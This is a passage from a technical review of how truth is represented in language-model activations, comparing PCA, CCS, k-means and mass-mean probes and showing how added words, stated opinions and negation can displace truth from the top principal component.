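| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 31% | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 |
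| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |

Vicidomini reports that the gap shrinks within each family as the know-rate rises. This is true of the two Llama models and roughly true of Qwen, but in the Gemma and Granite families the model with the higher know-rate has the larger gap. Across all 14 models, the correlation between know-rate and gap is −0.08, although know-rates are not strictly comparable between families.

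In the Gemma models, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, barely changed the full probe's score (0.875 before, 0.883 after) but raised the first axis's score from 0.777 to 0.876. Truth seems to have become more prominent without becoming much easier to detect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same comparison shows only a small change in the same direction.

### Mixing different kinds of text

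Mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA produces by far the largest gap. Vicidomini's explanation is that the truth direction differs between kinds of fact, so no single axis can represent truth for all of them.

A difference in average score between the two datasets could have the same effect. Suppose an axis separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.79 within each dataset, but the scores in one dataset are all shifted up by three standard deviations. Many false statements from that dataset would then outscore true ones from the other, and the AUROC for the mixture would fall to about 0.67. A full probe can use other directions to cancel this offset. Centring each dataset separately would show how much of the gap the offset causes.

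Vicidomini has more direct evidence that directions differ. An earlier analysis of a Qwen model used statements without final full stops, covering eight types of fact. The first principal component of all the data had a cosine of 0.99 with the axis for one type, the continent to which a place belongs. This type dominated the component because its difference vectors were the largest and most consistent. The continent axis pointed the opposite way to the axes for facts about languages, so a classifier using the overall component would tend to label true statements about languages as false and false ones as true.

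Whether a first axis separates true from false statements also depends on the type of fact. Vicidomini later fitted a separate axis for each of 33 types, using statements that ended with a full stop. In OLMo-2-1B, only 13 axes reached an AUROC above 0.6, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2B.

Canavan and colleagues tried a harder mixture in Llama 3.1 70B, combining solutions to school mathematics problems with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good truth direction should spread the mathematics scores widely and keep the opinion scores near the middle. They measured the mathematics' share of the variance in scores, weighting both kinds of text equally. This share was below 60% for every method that had no labels from the mixed data, including PCA, even though some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics alone. A large part of the variance along a direction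 that separates true from false can therefore come from texts that are neither.

### The wording of the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA. Each prompt gave a question and a proposed answer, randomly true or false. In each contrast pair, the label "True" followed the answer in one text and "False" followed it in the other.

- The default prompt gave only the question, the answer and the request for a judgment.
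- The literal prompt first gave instructions to interpret questions literally, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
- The professor prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

In Chinchilla, the top component was much more accurate with the literal and professor prompts than with the default. Plots of the first three components showed no grouping by truth with the default prompt and somewhat clearer groups with the other two. The differences between prompts were less consistent in the instruction-tuned T5 model, and in the original T5 most accuracies were near chance with every prompt.

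Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on such irrelevant details. But the instructions are not entirely irrelevant. TruthfulQA relies on common misconceptions, and the default prompt leaves unclear whether "true" means correct or commonly said, while the literal prompt makes this clear. Even so, a user without labels could not tell which of the three prompts made truth the first principal component.

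The experiment doesn't show whether the default prompt lowers truth's rank or weakens its representation. A supervised probe could normally distinguish these cases, but Farquhar and colleagues report the probe's accuracy on its training data. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit its training labels well even if the activations contain little information about truth.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares the truth directions found by supervised probes trained on plain statements and on the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were nearly perpendicular for simple facts, while probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. Replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge, so the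 change of last token does not explain the difference. Measuring rank by the cosine with a truth direction therefore makes sense only if that direction comes from the same prompt.

Rewording the prompt does not always change which feature the top component follows most closely. Canavan and colleagues used prompts that asked about either the factual correctness or the political stance of claims in LIAR, a political dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top component followed stance more closely than correctness under both prompts.

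Using several prompt templates instead of one does not reliably help. Farquhar and colleagues found that a single template did slightly worse on BoolQ for Chinchilla and T5, but slightly better on IMDb for Chinchilla and on DBpedia for T5.

### Suffixes and layers

Adding a full stop to the end of each text has a mild effect, and longer endings can do more harm. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports CCS accuracy after adding a full stop, "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:". The tests used the same easy datasets as the random-probe experiments.

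| Model and layer | Full stop | "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, last encoder layer | No effect | No effect |
| UnifiedQA, eight layers earlier | No effect | No effect |
| GPT-J, last layer | No effect | Much lower accuracy |
| GPT-J, eight layers earlier | Little effect | Higher accuracy than at the last layer |

A supervised probe on GPT-J's last layer did well with every suffix, so the information was still there. Roger suggests that GPT-J's last layer mainly keeps what helps predict the next token, and that a distracting suffix changes what is useful for that prediction. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its output to a decoder instead of predicting the next token, which may explain why the suffixes made no difference there.

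These tests did not include PCA, which may be more sensitive to the full stop. In Llama-2-7b, the median CCS probe kept 98% accuracy on cities and countries at the full stop, while component 1 fell to 51%. So although the full stop did no harm in the GPT-J tests, we can infer little from them about how the top component would have done.

Vicidomini's results show that the leading axis can become much less predictive of truth within a few layers. When Vicidomini refitted the axis three layers after the best layer in nine models, AUROC fell in all nine, from 0.748 to 0.574 in TinyLlama-1.1B and from 0.831 to 0.793 in Qwen2.5-3B. Some decline is expected because the best layer was chosen for its high score, but the larger drops far exceed the sampling error.

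The results also depend on which part of a layer the researcher records. Each layer adds two outputs to the residual stream, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. At the best layer, the leading axis fitted to attention's output alone had a higher AUROC than the one fitted to the residual stream in all 14 models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attention axis reached 0.821, close to the 0.831 of a full probe on the residual stream, while the residual stream axis reached 0.690. Truth is less prominent in the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of all earlier layers.

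Vicidomini then removed the feed-forward outputs from the three layers after the best one. This raised the AUROC of a refitted axis in all nine models tested, for example from 0.551 to 0.744 in Llama-3.2-1B. The feed-forward networks in those layers evidently help push truth out of the leading direction.

The best layer also depends on the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, supervised probes on Llama-3.1-8B were nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32 on statements about which country a city is in. On one-step arithmetic, AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked much later. If researchers compare datasets at one fixed layer, truth may rank low only because the model has not yet computed the answer. In Chinchilla, however, Farquhar and colleagues found broadly similar results at different depths.

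### Which models researchers have tested

| Source | Models | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | T5 (11 billion parameters), its instruction-tuned version, Chinchilla (70 billion) | Accuracy of component 1, plots of components 1–3 |
| Schouten and Bloem | Llama-2-7b | Accuracy of each of components 1–5 |
| Canavan and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | Accuracy and AUROC of component 1 and of combined components |
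| Vicidomini | 14 models of about 0.5 to 3 billion | AUROC of the first uncentred axis |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Llama 3 and Gemma 2, 2 to 9 billion | Supervised directions and their variance |

The component-by-component comparison of the answer and the full stop comes from one 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023. The evidence on later components is less precise for the two 70-billion-parameter models. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the first three components for Chinchilla. In some cases where component 1 followed another feature, the points still grouped by the correct answer, but the paper gives no separate accuracies for components 2 and 3. Canavan and colleagues also combined the scores of the first 128 or 256 components, which does not show where truth ranks among them.

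Truth does not clearly rank higher in larger models. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-3B, the first axis's score rises from 0.705 to 0.831, but the full probe's score rises almost as much, and the gap between them stays between 0.05 and 0.06. These studies include hardly any models released since the end of 2024, and none trained to reason at length before answering.

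## When another feature takes the first component

The argument for a high rank assumes that the two texts in a contrast pair differ mainly in their answer word and in whether they are true. But the Cluster-Norm experiments showed that the first component can still correspond to a distracting word that both texts share. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found the same with random words and with stated opinions.

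### What subtraction cancels

Let *r* be +1 for the "Yes" text and −1 for the "No" text. Let *g* be +1 or −1 depending on some property of the question, such as which of two words it contains. There are four combinations of answer and property, and we can always write their mean activations as

*m* + *r* *u*/2 + *g* *v* + *r* *g* *k* *w*/2.

Here *m* is the overall mean, *u* is the effect of the answer word and *v* is the effect of the property. The last term is an interaction, with size *k* along a unit vector *w*. It measures how far the effect of the answer word depends on the property. Subtracting the "No" text from the "Yes" text gives

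*d* = *u* + *g* *k* *w*.

The property's own effect, *v*, cancels however large it is. Per-answer centring then removes *u* and leaves *g* *k* *w*, which has a variance of *k*² if both values of the property are equally common. So a shared feature can affect the centred difference vectors only by interacting with the answer.

Truth is also an interaction. Let *y* be +1 when "Yes" is correct and −1 when "No" is correct. A text is true when *r* and *y* have the same sign, so its truth is the product *r* *y*. The truth term *r* *y* *a* *t*/2 leaves *y* *a* *t* in the difference, as in the one-signal model. The premise therefore requires truth to be the strongest interaction between the answer and any feature of the question. In the worked example, truth has a variance of 10, so an interaction with a variance of 20 would outrank it, even though the two texts in each pair share the question feature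 behind that interaction.

### Do models represent such interactions?

If a model only added up the effects of unrelated features, *k* would be zero and a random word could not matter. Sam Marks expected models to work this way and doubted Farquhar and colleagues' results. Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, replied that models also represent combinations of features. The relevant combination here is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two features is true. With features coded as +1 and −1, XOR equals −*r* *g*.

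Marks tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), using Llama-2-13B and statements about which country a city is in. Marks negated half the statements, and began half of the full set with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Marks then trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They could also detect the XOR of the two with near-perfect accuracy, although the model has no obvious use for it.

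A probe can reach 75% accuracy on an XOR without any interaction between the features. It can do this by detecting whether at least one feature is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. Near-perfect accuracy is well above that. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, so the interaction depends on what the model learned in training.

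Marks also centred the negated and affirmative statements separately. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR of "not" with the speaker's name. Per-answer centring has the same limitation.

In the activations themselves, the presence of "not" appeared along the first principal component and the speaker's name along the third, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. If the two texts in each pair differ in one of these features and share the other, subtraction cancels the shared feature and centring removes the one that differs, but their XOR remains. A feature that ranks low in single activations can therefore rank high in difference vectors.

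Results reported in replies to the post limit how far this generalizes. One commenter tried to repeat the test with speakers' names and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in an unnamed internal model. Probes exceeded 90% on each feature but reached at most 75% on the XOR, which is no better than the shortcut can achieve. Another commenter found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer at one point in training. Some models, or some pairs of features, may have interactions too weak for a linear probe to detect.

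The replies also offer two explanations for the interactions. They could come from interference, because a model computes many features with the same components and so represents one feature slightly differently when another is present. They could also be useful, because a model that represents two features and their XOR can read any logical combination of the two linearly. One commenter thought both explanations were partly right and expected useful features to receive more variance than accidental ones. The commenter also pointed out that truth is an XOR in contrast pairs but could still be a basic feature for the model. On this view, truth should usually outrank the interactions of irrelevant words because it is more useful to the model.

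### Adding a random word

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Chinchilla using film reviews. In the default version, each text ended in "positive" or "negative". In the modified version, they added a word unrelated to the review after the answer in both texts of a pair. The word was "Banana" for a random half of the questions and "Shed" for the other half.

With the default prompt, the top component classified the reviews accurately. With the added words, its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and it instead separated "Banana" questions from "Shed" questions with high accuracy. A plot of the first three components still showed a weaker grouping by the correct answer, so truth had lost the top rank but was still present in the leading components. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which is true of PCA almost by definition.

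On DBpedia, the first component instead matched the correct answer and the second matched the added word, so the top-component classifier still did well. The same two words can therefore rank above or below truth in the same model, depending on the questions. The original T5 showed the same pattern as Chinchilla on film reviews and reading comprehension, with lower accuracies, while its instruction-tuned version was less affected by the added words.

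The word's position may have strengthened its effect, because "Banana" or "Shed" came last and Farquhar and colleagues recorded the activation there. Information about the preceding "positive" or "negative" had to reach that token through attention, and the model may have used it differently at "Banana" than at "Shed", which would create this kind of interaction.

An even split also maximises the added word's variance. If a fraction *f* of questions contained one word and the rest the other, the interaction's variance after centring would be 4*f*(1 − *f*)*k*², by the same algebra as for label balance. Suppose that, with an even split, a competing feature has a variance of 20, of which 1 is noise, and truth has a variance of 10. With a 95/5 split, the competing feature's variance would fall to 19 × 0.19 + 1, or about 4.6, and truth would outrank it. Cluster-Norm, the remedy described earlier,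 restored truth to the first component for random words in another model.

### Adding an opinion

Opinions are a more realistic distraction than random words. Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review they added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, before asking the model for its own answer.

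In Chinchilla, the top component accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's sentiment. In a plot of the first three components, the main groups corresponded to Alice's opinion, and each contained subgroups for the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of times Alice's opinion appeared, from zero to seven. One mention was enough to make the methods follow Alice in Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took more mentions in the instruction-tuned T5. We would expect this if repetition enlarges the opinion's interaction until it exceeds truth's. If the opinions are random and unrelated to the correct answers, the first component should switch from truth to Alice's opinion when the opinion's variance exceeds truth's.

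| Feature added | Model and data | What component 1 follows | Weaker grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Chinchilla, film reviews | The added word | Correct answer |
| Random word | Chinchilla, DBpedia | Correct answer | The added word |
| Stated opinion | Chinchilla, film reviews | Alice's opinion | Correct answer |

Outside an experiment, an expert's opinion would usually correlate with the truth, which would make the problem harder to notice. Suppose Alice is right 80% of the time, and the opinion and truth directions have variances of 20 and 10, each including 1 from noise. The first component then lies about 29 degrees from the opinion direction, towards the truth direction. It still matches Alice's opinion in 99% of the cases where she is wrong, and its accuracy is about 80%. A researcher who saw only that accuracy could easily mistake the component for a moderately good truth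 direction.

It is also unclear whether the component represents an opinion or just a match between two words, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. When Alice says "positive", the text ending in "positive" repeats her word and the text ending in "negative" does not. In the notation above, *g* is Alice's word and *r* is the answer, so agreement with Alice and a match between words are both the product *r* *g*. Stating Alice's opinion without using either answer word would help separate the two interpretations.

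It is similarly unclear whether a component that predicts correct answers on film reviews represents truth. Marks suggests that combinations such as "the review contains 'awesome'" and "the answer is 'positive'" could predict correct answers fairly well. A probe could combine many of these even if the model did not represent whether the completed text is true. The first component could therefore be highly accurate on film reviews but fail on other kinds of question.

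### An opinion the model has to infer

In a third experiment, the prompt gave three worked examples from DBpedia, in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company. It explained that Alice was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", but it never stated her opinion about the question being tested. Half of the test questions were about companies.

In Chinchilla, PCA kept its high accuracy on company questions, while almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers. The first three components showed four clusters, divided by the correct choice and by whether the topic was a company. The company split was already somewhat visible with ordinary examples, and the anti-capitalist prompt made it clearer.

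The company split does not show that a leading component represented Alice's answers. Alice is wrong about companies and right about other topics, so her answer is a product of correctness and topic. No weighted sum of a correctness score and a topic score can reproduce it, because the weight on correctness would have to be negative for companies and positive for other topics. Many CCS probes did predict Alice's answers, so the difference vectors must also vary along a further direction that combines correctness and topic. PCA's high accuracy means that this direction was not the first component.

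The instruction-tuned T5 also kept high accuracy. Its top component tracked the correct choice, and a second grouping tracked the company topic. Farquhar and colleagues attribute truth's first place mostly to luck, since the topic could easily have come first. The method did not guarantee this order, but we would also expect it if models give more variance to useful features. The paper does not report how far apart the two variances were.

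### Truth in affirmative and negated statements

Researchers deliberately added those words and opinions. Negation is a common part of language, and it too can take the first component.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) sought to explain why classifiers trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. They found that true and false statements separate along different directions in the two cases, and that both directions lie in a two-dimensional subspace. One direction in this subspace is a general truth direction, along which true statements differ from false ones in the same way whether affirmative or negated. Along the other, which they call the polarity-sensitive truth direction, the difference reverses when the statement is negated. The paper reports this structure in four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

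We can describe the plane with the same algebra as before. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *q* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant, the mean activations of the four kinds of statement are

τ *G* + τ *q* *P* + *q* *N*.

*G* is general truth, and *N* is the difference between affirmative and negated statements. *P* is the interaction between truth and polarity, and points along the polarity-sensitive direction. Marks found this kind of signal in Llama-2-13B, where the XOR of truth and "not" was still readable after affirmative and negated statements were centred separately.

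*P* is easy to confuse with *N* because writers often call *P* the "polarity direction". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Bürger and colleagues' classifier that fits a truth direction by least squares and a polarity direction by logistic regression, then combines the scores on both. A regression that learns to separate affirmative from negated statements may produce a direction closer to *N* than to *P*. When both statements in a pair have the same polarity, *N* cancels but *P* does not.

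Vicidomini tested which direction comes first among the principal components in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each fact appeared in true and false versions of both an affirmative and a negated statement. The affirmative truth direction, *t*_A, was the mean activation on true affirmative statements minus the mean on false ones, and *t*_N was the same difference for negated statements. Their sum points along *G* and their difference along *P*.

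At layer 14, an axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the activations did contain a signal that separated the true ones from the false ones.

Vicidomini then ran the decomposition on true-minus-false differences from pairs of both polarities, without labeling which pairs were negated. At layer 15, the first axis had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Vicidomini presents this as a way to recover polarity without polarity labels. But the first axis fails as a truth classifier, because the end that marks true affirmative statements marks false negated ones. With equal numbers of each polarity, its accuracy would be about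 50%.

### Why polarity outranks general truth

The order of the two directions depends on the angle between *t*_A and *t*_N. Suppose both have length *L*, and their cosine is *c*. The squared lengths of their sum and difference are

|*t*_A + *t*_N|² = 2*L*²(1 + *c*)

|*t*_A − *t*_N|² = 2*L*²(1 − *c*).

The sum and difference are perpendicular because their dot product is *L*² − *L*² = 0, so with equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, they are the principal axes of the average differences. Dividing each squared length by their total, 4*L*², gives a share of (1 + *c*)/2 for general truth and (1 − *c*)/2 for the polarity-sensitive direction.

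| Cosine of *t*_A and *t*_N | General truth | Polarity-sensitive truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.415 | 29% | 71% |
| −0.9 | 5% | 95% |

The two directions swap rank when *c* changes sign. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415. Assuming equal lengths, the formula then gives the polarity-sensitive direction about 71% of the variance within the plane. The cosine was measured at layer 14 but the match with the first axis at layer 15, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth directions depend strongly on the layer. Even so, the formula correctly predicts which direction comes first.

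If the cosine were near zero, the two shares would be almost equal, and PCA could mix the two directions, as it can with any components of similar variance.

Unequal numbers of the two polarities also rotate the first axis. With a cosine of −0.415 and four fifths of the pairs affirmative, the first axis lies about 6 degrees from *t*_A. It would classify affirmative pairs correctly and negated ones backwards, so with little noise its accuracy would be about 80%. As with the expert's opinion, the first component could look like an imperfect truth direction even though its errors are systematic.

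### Variance explained in class means

The 71% is a share of the variance in class means, which average over all statements of one kind. Individual difference vectors also contain noise and unrelated features. If the truth plane accounts for 10% of the variance in these vectors, the polarity-sensitive direction has about 7% of the total and general truth about 3%. Another feature with 20% would outrank both.

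Averaging can greatly increase the truth plane's share of the variance. Suppose the plane contributes 10 units of variance to the individual differences and everything else contributes 90. Averaging 100 independent pairs of each polarity reduces the 90 units to 0.9 but leaves the plane's 10 unchanged, so the plane's share rises from 10% to about 92%.

The number of averages also limits the number of components. One average difference for affirmative pairs and one for negated pairs span at most two dimensions, so two components always explain all their variance, even if the averages are mostly noise. Four class means span at most three dimensions after centring. A high percentage of variance explained in class means is therefore weak evidence of where truth would rank among the principal components of thousands of individual difference vectors.

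### Pairing a statement with its negation

The choice of pairs determines whether *P* appears in the difference vectors. Vicidomini's pairs contain a true and a false statement of the same polarity. Another option is to subtract the negated version of a statement from the affirmative one, for example "Chicago is not in the United States" from "Chicago is in the United States". Truth and polarity then both change sign within the pair, so their product stays the same and *P* cancels.

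| Difference | General truth | Polarity-sensitive truth | Affirmative versus negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| True minus false, same polarity | 2*G* | 2*q* *P* | 0 |
| Affirmative minus negated | 2τ *G* | 0 | 2*N* |

In the second row, τ refers to the affirmative statement. *N* has the same sign in every pair, so centring removes it. General truth remains if half the affirmative statements are true. The result is exact for the class means, but individual statements can differ in other ways.

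Vicidomini avoided pairing statements with their negations, partly because negation would mix polarity with truth. This concern is sound if the decomposition is uncentred, because the polarity term 2*N* would stay in every difference vector and could take the first component. Centring the affirmative and negated statements separately, as Marks did, would remove that term.

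## What clustering and mass-mean directions add

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, whether or not the activations form separate groups. Clustering methods search for such groups. The mass-mean direction uses labels, and runs from the mean activation of the false texts to the mean activation of the true ones.

### K-means and the top component

K-means with two clusters starts from two centres and assigns each difference vector to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them, so the best split has the most variance between groups.

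In the worked example, truth has a variance of 10 and a competing feature has 20. Splitting the vectors by truth gives a between-group variance of about 9. If the competing feature follows a bell curve, splitting it at its mean gives 20 × 2/π, or about 12.7, so k-means picks the competing feature over truth, as PCA does. K-means has a small advantage, because its best split is truth whenever the bell-shaped feature's variance is below about 14, while PCA ranks truth first only when that variance is below 10. If the competing feature also takes two values, with the same noise as truth, this advantage disappears and both methods pick whichever feature has more variance.

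This may explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that k-means and PCA performed similarly in all their experiments. Each of their distractors took two values, such as "Banana" or "Shed". With Chinchilla, k-means, like the top component, predicted the added word on film reviews and the correct answer on DBpedia topics.

K-means and PCA also failed together in the original T5 model, where both were near chance on DBpedia with the standard prompt. In the experiment about the anti-capitalist Alice, both behaved like CCS, which was about 60% accurate on other topics and much better on companies. Farquhar and colleagues think the CCS probe had mostly learned to detect whether the topic was a company. They did not measure how often k-means and PCA agreed on individual questions.

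K-means always returns two groups, even if the data form a single cloud, so its success does not show that true and false answers form separate clusters. The bimodality search tests for separate groups more directly, but it was hardly more accurate than the top component when averaged over the models other than T0.

### Readable directions without separate clusters

Vicidomini used a centroid-separation ratio to measure how far apart true and false statements lie in Qwen2.5-1.5B, based on the first three axes of the difference vectors. The ratio compares the distance between the two groups' averages with the spread of the points, although the paper does not give its formula. Vicidomini interprets values below one as meaning that the groups overlap.

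The last column of the table converts the first axis's AUROC into the distance between the group averages, assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Data | Centroid-separation ratio | AUROC of the first axis | Distance along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.55 | 0.795 | 1.17 standard deviations |
| TruthfulQA | 0.51 | 0.656 | 0.57 standard deviations |

The ratio was 0.48 for the mixture of the two datasets. It is an insensitive measure, since it barely changes between CounterFact and TruthfulQA even though the distance along the axis halves. Vicidomini points out that the second and third axes add spread without separating the groups, which lowers the ratio.

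Two equally large bell curves of the same width combine into a histogram with two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At that distance, the best threshold classifies 84% of statements correctly and the AUROC is 0.92. A direction can therefore be fairly accurate without any visible gap between true and false statements. On Vicidomini's common facts, the first axis has an AUROC of 0.938, so its histogram would have only a slight dip.

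These results are for single statements. Difference vectors, in which topics largely cancel, can form much clearer groups. In Schouten and Bloem's results for the answer token, component 1 was at least 94% accurate on four datasets. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 94% or more means the two groups are at least 3.1 standard deviations apart.

### The mass-mean direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, propose a simple way to estimate a truth direction from labelled statements. If μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the true and false statements, the mass-mean direction is

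θ = μ_true − μ_false.

For contrast pairs, θ is the average of the difference vectors after reversing the sign of those where "No" is correct. If "Yes" is correct for a proportion *p* of the questions, the model from the earlier sections gives

θ = *a* *t* + (2*p* − 1)*u*,

where *a* *t* is the truth signal and *u* is the effect of the answer word. With *a* = 3 and *u* of length 20, even a 60/40 split adds an answer-word component of length 4, which is longer than the truth signal. Per-answer centring fixes this. It leaves 4*p*(1 − *p*)*a* *t*, which points along *t* whatever the balance, provided both answers are sometimes correct.

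For true-minus-false differences between statements, θ is simply the average difference vector, which centring would remove.

The mass-mean direction has no detection threshold like PCA's. With equal noise in *D* dimensions and *n* balanced pairs, its squared cosine with *t* is about

*s* / (*s* + *D*/*n*),

where *s* is the signal variance divided by the noise variance in each direction. The table compares it with the top component for 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions.

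| *s* | Cosine of component 1 with *t* | Cosine of mass-mean with *t* | Accuracy of component 1 | Accuracy of mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 68% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 82% | 89% |
| 9 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 98% | 99% |

Labels help most when the truth signal is weak. They also prevent a strong competing feature from dominating the direction, because a feature unrelated to truth has nearly the same average in the true and false groups.

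### Why the best classifier can point elsewhere

Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the mass-mean direction recovers the truth direction but is not the best classifier. In this case, an unrelated feature lies along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

For example, suppose a true statement adds (1, 0) to an activation and a false one subtracts it. The statement's topic independently adds or subtracts (0.6, 0.8), so there are four possible activations.

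| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, topic 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| True, topic 2 | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| False, topic 1 | (−0.4, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| False, topic 2 | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The mass-mean direction, (1, 0), sorts all four correctly, but the topic pushes two of the scores close to zero, where a little noise could cause errors. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to the topic's effect, so the topic cannot change its scores. This direction also leaves the widest gap between true and false, and logistic regression converges to it when the classes are perfectly separable.

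The rank of truth also depends on which of the two directions we use. The principal components of these four points have variances of 1.6 and 0.4. The mass-mean direction is closest to component 1, so it ranks first, and it accounts for 68% of the total variance. The best classifier's direction is closest to component 2, so it ranks second, and it accounts for 32%. In both cases, the cosine with the closest component is 0.89.

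Marks and Tegmark's covariance-corrected version replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's average. This has the same form as *C*⁻¹*t*, the best classifier in the one-signal model. If we add a little noise equally in every direction to the example, the corrected direction is close to (0.8, −0.6).

The correction is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classification method Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction when the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and the data is unlimited. They use the correction only when the test and training statements come from the same dataset. Otherwise they use θ uncorrected.

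### Probes that favor low-variance directions

With limited data, a supervised probe can move even further from the truth direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why for least-squares regression. The weight that a probe gives to each principal component is

*c* / (*v* + λ/*n*),

where *v* is the variance along the component, *c* is its covariance with the target, and *n* is the number of examples. The number λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights.

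In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance. For a component with variance *v*, the typical size of this covariance is proportional to √*v*. An unregularized probe divides the covariance by *v*, so the component's weight grows like 1/√*v* as its variance shrinks. Thousands of low-variance components can then outweigh the one that carries the signal.

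Suppose the worked example has 10,000 labelled pairs in 4,096 dimensions. An unregularized least-squares probe would then be about 82 degrees from *t*, according to the standard formula for sampling error. It would still classify about 99% of new pairs correctly, because its extra weight falls on directions that hardly vary. But its direction would have only 0.2% of the variance, compared with 10% for *t*, so using it to measure the prominence of truth would give a large underestimate.

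Strong regularization has the opposite effect. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and for true/false labels the vector of covariances is proportional to the mass-mean direction. A heavily regularized least-squares probe and a mass-mean probe therefore give nearly the same rank.

Emneby and colleagues tested which directions a small transformer and Llama-2-7b use. In Llama, the target was a person's year of birth. They replaced one person's score along a direction with another person's and measured the error in predicting the second person's decade of birth. The error was 13.7 without intervention.

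| Direction | Variance along it | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.02 | 13.7 |
| Regularized probe with the lowest error after the swap | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained directly on the results of swaps | 8.3 | 6.4 |

The unregularized probe predicted birth years best on its training data, but swapping scores along it had no effect on the model's answers. Swapping along the other two directions changed the answers substantially, even though both had far less variance than the first principal component of the activations (25,570). A model can therefore use a direction that has a tiny share of the variance in single activations.

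The result concerns birth year rather than truth, and the theory covers numerical targets, while most truth probes use logistic regression. It is still a reason to be cautious about ranks based on weakly regularized probes.

### Principal components of individual statements

Marks and Tegmark also ran PCA, but on the activations of individual statements rather than on differences between paired texts. They subtracted only each dataset's overall mean, which doesn't cancel the variation between statements.

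Instead, they limited that variation by writing each dataset to a fixed template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They also compared only numbers between 51 and 99, because with a wider range the top components mostly reflected the size of the numbers.

On these datasets, true and false statements separated within the top two principal components in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. This is stronger evidence that truth is prominent than the same result for difference vectors would be, because the activations also vary with everything else they encode. But the statements followed simple templates, which removed much of that other variation.

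Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the closing full stop. They had found by experiment that activations at the end of a statement influence whether the model goes on to call it true. When they used the last word instead, the top components sometimes grouped statements by that word, for example putting statements ending in "China" together whether or not they were true.

The first principal component for statements about cities also separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including more varied ones from earlier research. But the directions from different datasets did not always align, and their alignment varied with model size and depth.

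| Statements | Model | How true and false separate |
|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Llama-2-7B | Statements cluster by surface features, such as the word "eighty" |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Llama-2-13B | In opposite directions |
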